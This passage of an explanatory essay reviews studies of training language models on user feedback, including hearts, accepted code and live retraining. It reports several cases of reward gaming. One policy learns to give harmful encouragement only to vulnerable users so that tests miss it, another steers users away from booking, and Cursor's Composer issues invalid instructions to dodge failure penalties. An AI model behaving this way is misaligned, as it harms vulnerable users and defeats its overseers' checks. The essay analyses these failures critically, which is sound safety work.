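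Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement, and the background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to give these users harmful encouragement and to treat everyone else properly. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. A test whose prompts contained no signs of vulnerability would miss the behavior. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the starting model.

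The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when such data made up 75% of the training examples, harmful behavior fell only a little. The policies did better on the standard tests, however, which could make a developer wrongly think the problem was solved.
- **Filtering the conversations.** Another language model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the false booking confirmations, but the policy then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

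The experiments show that a small group of users can be enough to teach a policy harmful behavior if the policy can recognize those users. They don't show how common such behavior would be with real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what simulated users approved of, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic.

### Heart reactions at Meta

The following year, Meta tested this kind of training on real users and found milder side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can add to replies from the company's chatbot. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

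Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The researchers built a dataset of 1 million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this reward. Two other reward models, trained on hired annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety.

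| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts in the live test | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The live test covered at least a million prompts for each version. A gain of 28% means about 1,280 replies per million received a heart, up from 1,000. By the researchers' calculation, the true gain was probably between 19% and 37%. But they treated every prompt as independent, even though they had assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, and one user can give many hearts. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and the 9.7% gain, which was only just statistically significant, could be due to chance.

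The paper's claim to have maintained helpfulness and safety is too strong. In the table, the helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the largest gain in hearts, and the safety score fell in both versions trained for hearts.

People often give a heart when they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking. Both policies trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks.

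Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it couldn't correct this kind of error.

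Across 10 earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 stored prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained directly to get hearts. A reward model can predict reactions to ordinary replies very well and still score a policy's unnecessary goodbyes too highly.

User feedback can also be a fixed dataset. The reward model learned from stored user reactions to earlier versions, then scored the new outputs that the policy produced during training. Users gave new judgments only in the live test.

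### Users compared with hired labelers

Developers give labelers tasks and written instructions, while users bring their own prompts and standards. Users' reactions are useful because they know what they wanted, and Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. But users may give a thumbs-up for different reasons, such as the answer being correct or kind, and the data don't record which.

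Only some users respond, and their conversations may be unusual. In Han and colleagues' data, hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations. Suppose emotional conversations make up 10% of all conversations but receive 80% of the hearts. A policy that gets 35% more hearts in those conversations and the same number elsewhere will raise total hearts by 28%, although the other 90% of conversations have not improved by this measure. In the real test, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

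A missing reaction is also hard to interpret, because most satisfied users never react. Han and colleagues' dataset still treats a reply without a heart as a negative example. A developer could reduce this bias by asking a random sample of users to rate a reply, though some would ignore the request. Users also rarely reward refusals, even when refusing is right. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases with little success and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

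Users also judge single replies by personal standards, and the "both are bad" votes on Arena suggest that these standards can rise over time. Thumbs-up data collected over a long period may therefore mix ratings based on different standards.

The policy can also learn more about users than about most labelers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. But a user's messages can reveal that person's opinions and weaknesses. Labelers who hold whole conversations with a model, as Anthropic's did, are closer to users in this respect.

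### Accepted and rejected code

Some user actions show more directly whether the user got the result they needed. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the company trains it. The user either accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or rejects it, and the reward comes directly from this action, without a reward model.

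In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A policy that maximizes this reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible later suggestions.

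The training method's calculation is correct only for actions sampled from the current policy, so Cursor must release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports 400 million requests a day, so each cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million, though not all of them lead to a suggestion.

According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions from the previous model, they would accept about 253 of 790 from the new one. The number of accepted suggestions would hardly change, but rejections would fall from 750 to 537, so the benefit is mainly fewer interruptions.

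The company reported these figures itself and doesn't describe the test behind them. It also doesn't compare the model with one trained once on the same amount of stored data, so the result doesn't show how much the frequent retraining contributed. Because acceptance was part of the reward, the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's, although a programmer has a better chance of noticing bad code than a flattered user has of noticing bad advice. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing too heavily on acceptance could favor many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub began to count how much accepted code stayed in the user's files.

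Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent train a model on the code that users finally keep. Their system, *Echo* (2026), records where the model offered a suggestion, waits until the user has finished working there, and takes the resulting code as the right answer. Another language model cuts this code to a suitable length. Like the expert's corrections in DAgger, the user's code shows the model what it should have done, not just whether it did well.

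The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Acceptance was not the training target, so it is a more independent measure than in Cursor's case. Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main training and kept improving how they selected and filtered the data, so the gain is better evidence for using corrections than for constantly collecting new ones. They also warn that the code users keep may be a quick workaround.

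Cursor later applied frequent retraining to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours, after testing it automatically for serious regressions. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

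Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. It edits files and runs commands by issuing instructions to other software, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which these instructions were invalid. Composer learned to issue invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. The second exploit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize Composer for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

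Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are less likely to succeed in a live product, because users who are trying to get work done will react badly. That holds if the reward reflects what users want and users can recognize a bad result. In both cases, Cursor's staff still had to find the fault and correct the reward.

### The argument for learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many more systems should keep learning after release. Their argument applies when a system can't reach the best possible policy with the time, data and computing available, and still receives a reward signal in use. Keeping the policy fixed then, they argue, wastes information that could improve it.

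A policy that was good at release may become worse for several reasons. The system's own actions can change its surroundings, as when a recommendation service changes what people like. Outside conditions, such as the programming libraries that developers use, also change. The goals may change, for example after a new law. Users will also bring situations that the training never covered.

Besides Cursor, the main example is Lyft, a ride-hailing company that in 2021 began using the results of earlier matches to update how it matches drivers with riders. Lyft tested the system by alternating it with other policies in live service, and reported more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Completed rides are a much more direct measure of Lyft's goal than heart reactions are of an answer's quality.

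One objection is that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them periodically. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as continual learning, but they would prefer the system to decide when to retrain. They criticize the usual practice of leaving that decision to people, who often make it after performance has fallen. The GPT-4o case is a reason for caution about letting the system decide, since people noticed the fault and chose to restore the earlier version while many users' reactions were favorable.

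Another objection is that broad training in advance may be enough. The researchers reply that such training gives a system a better start but can't cover every later change. They concede that some systems, such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly, don't need further learning.

They also concede that feedback may be rare, delayed or misleading, and limit their claim to signals that developers can trust. That limit excludes much of the feedback chat users provide. Hearts and thumbs-up are easy to count, but OpenAI's and Meta's results show that a policy can earn more of them without becoming more useful. The first of their four reasons adds to this difficulty, because a system that can change what people like can raise its reward by making them easier to please, and further learning would strengthen that behavior.

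The safety objection to frequent updates is that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as conditions change, and they recommend constant monitoring with an earlier policy ready as a replacement. But frequent releases leave little time for slow checks, which were the only ones that detected signs of trouble with GPT-4o before its release. OpenAI needed about two days of public use to recognize the problem. On Composer's fastest schedule, a company would release nine more versions in that time, each trained partly on users' reactions to the faulty ones.
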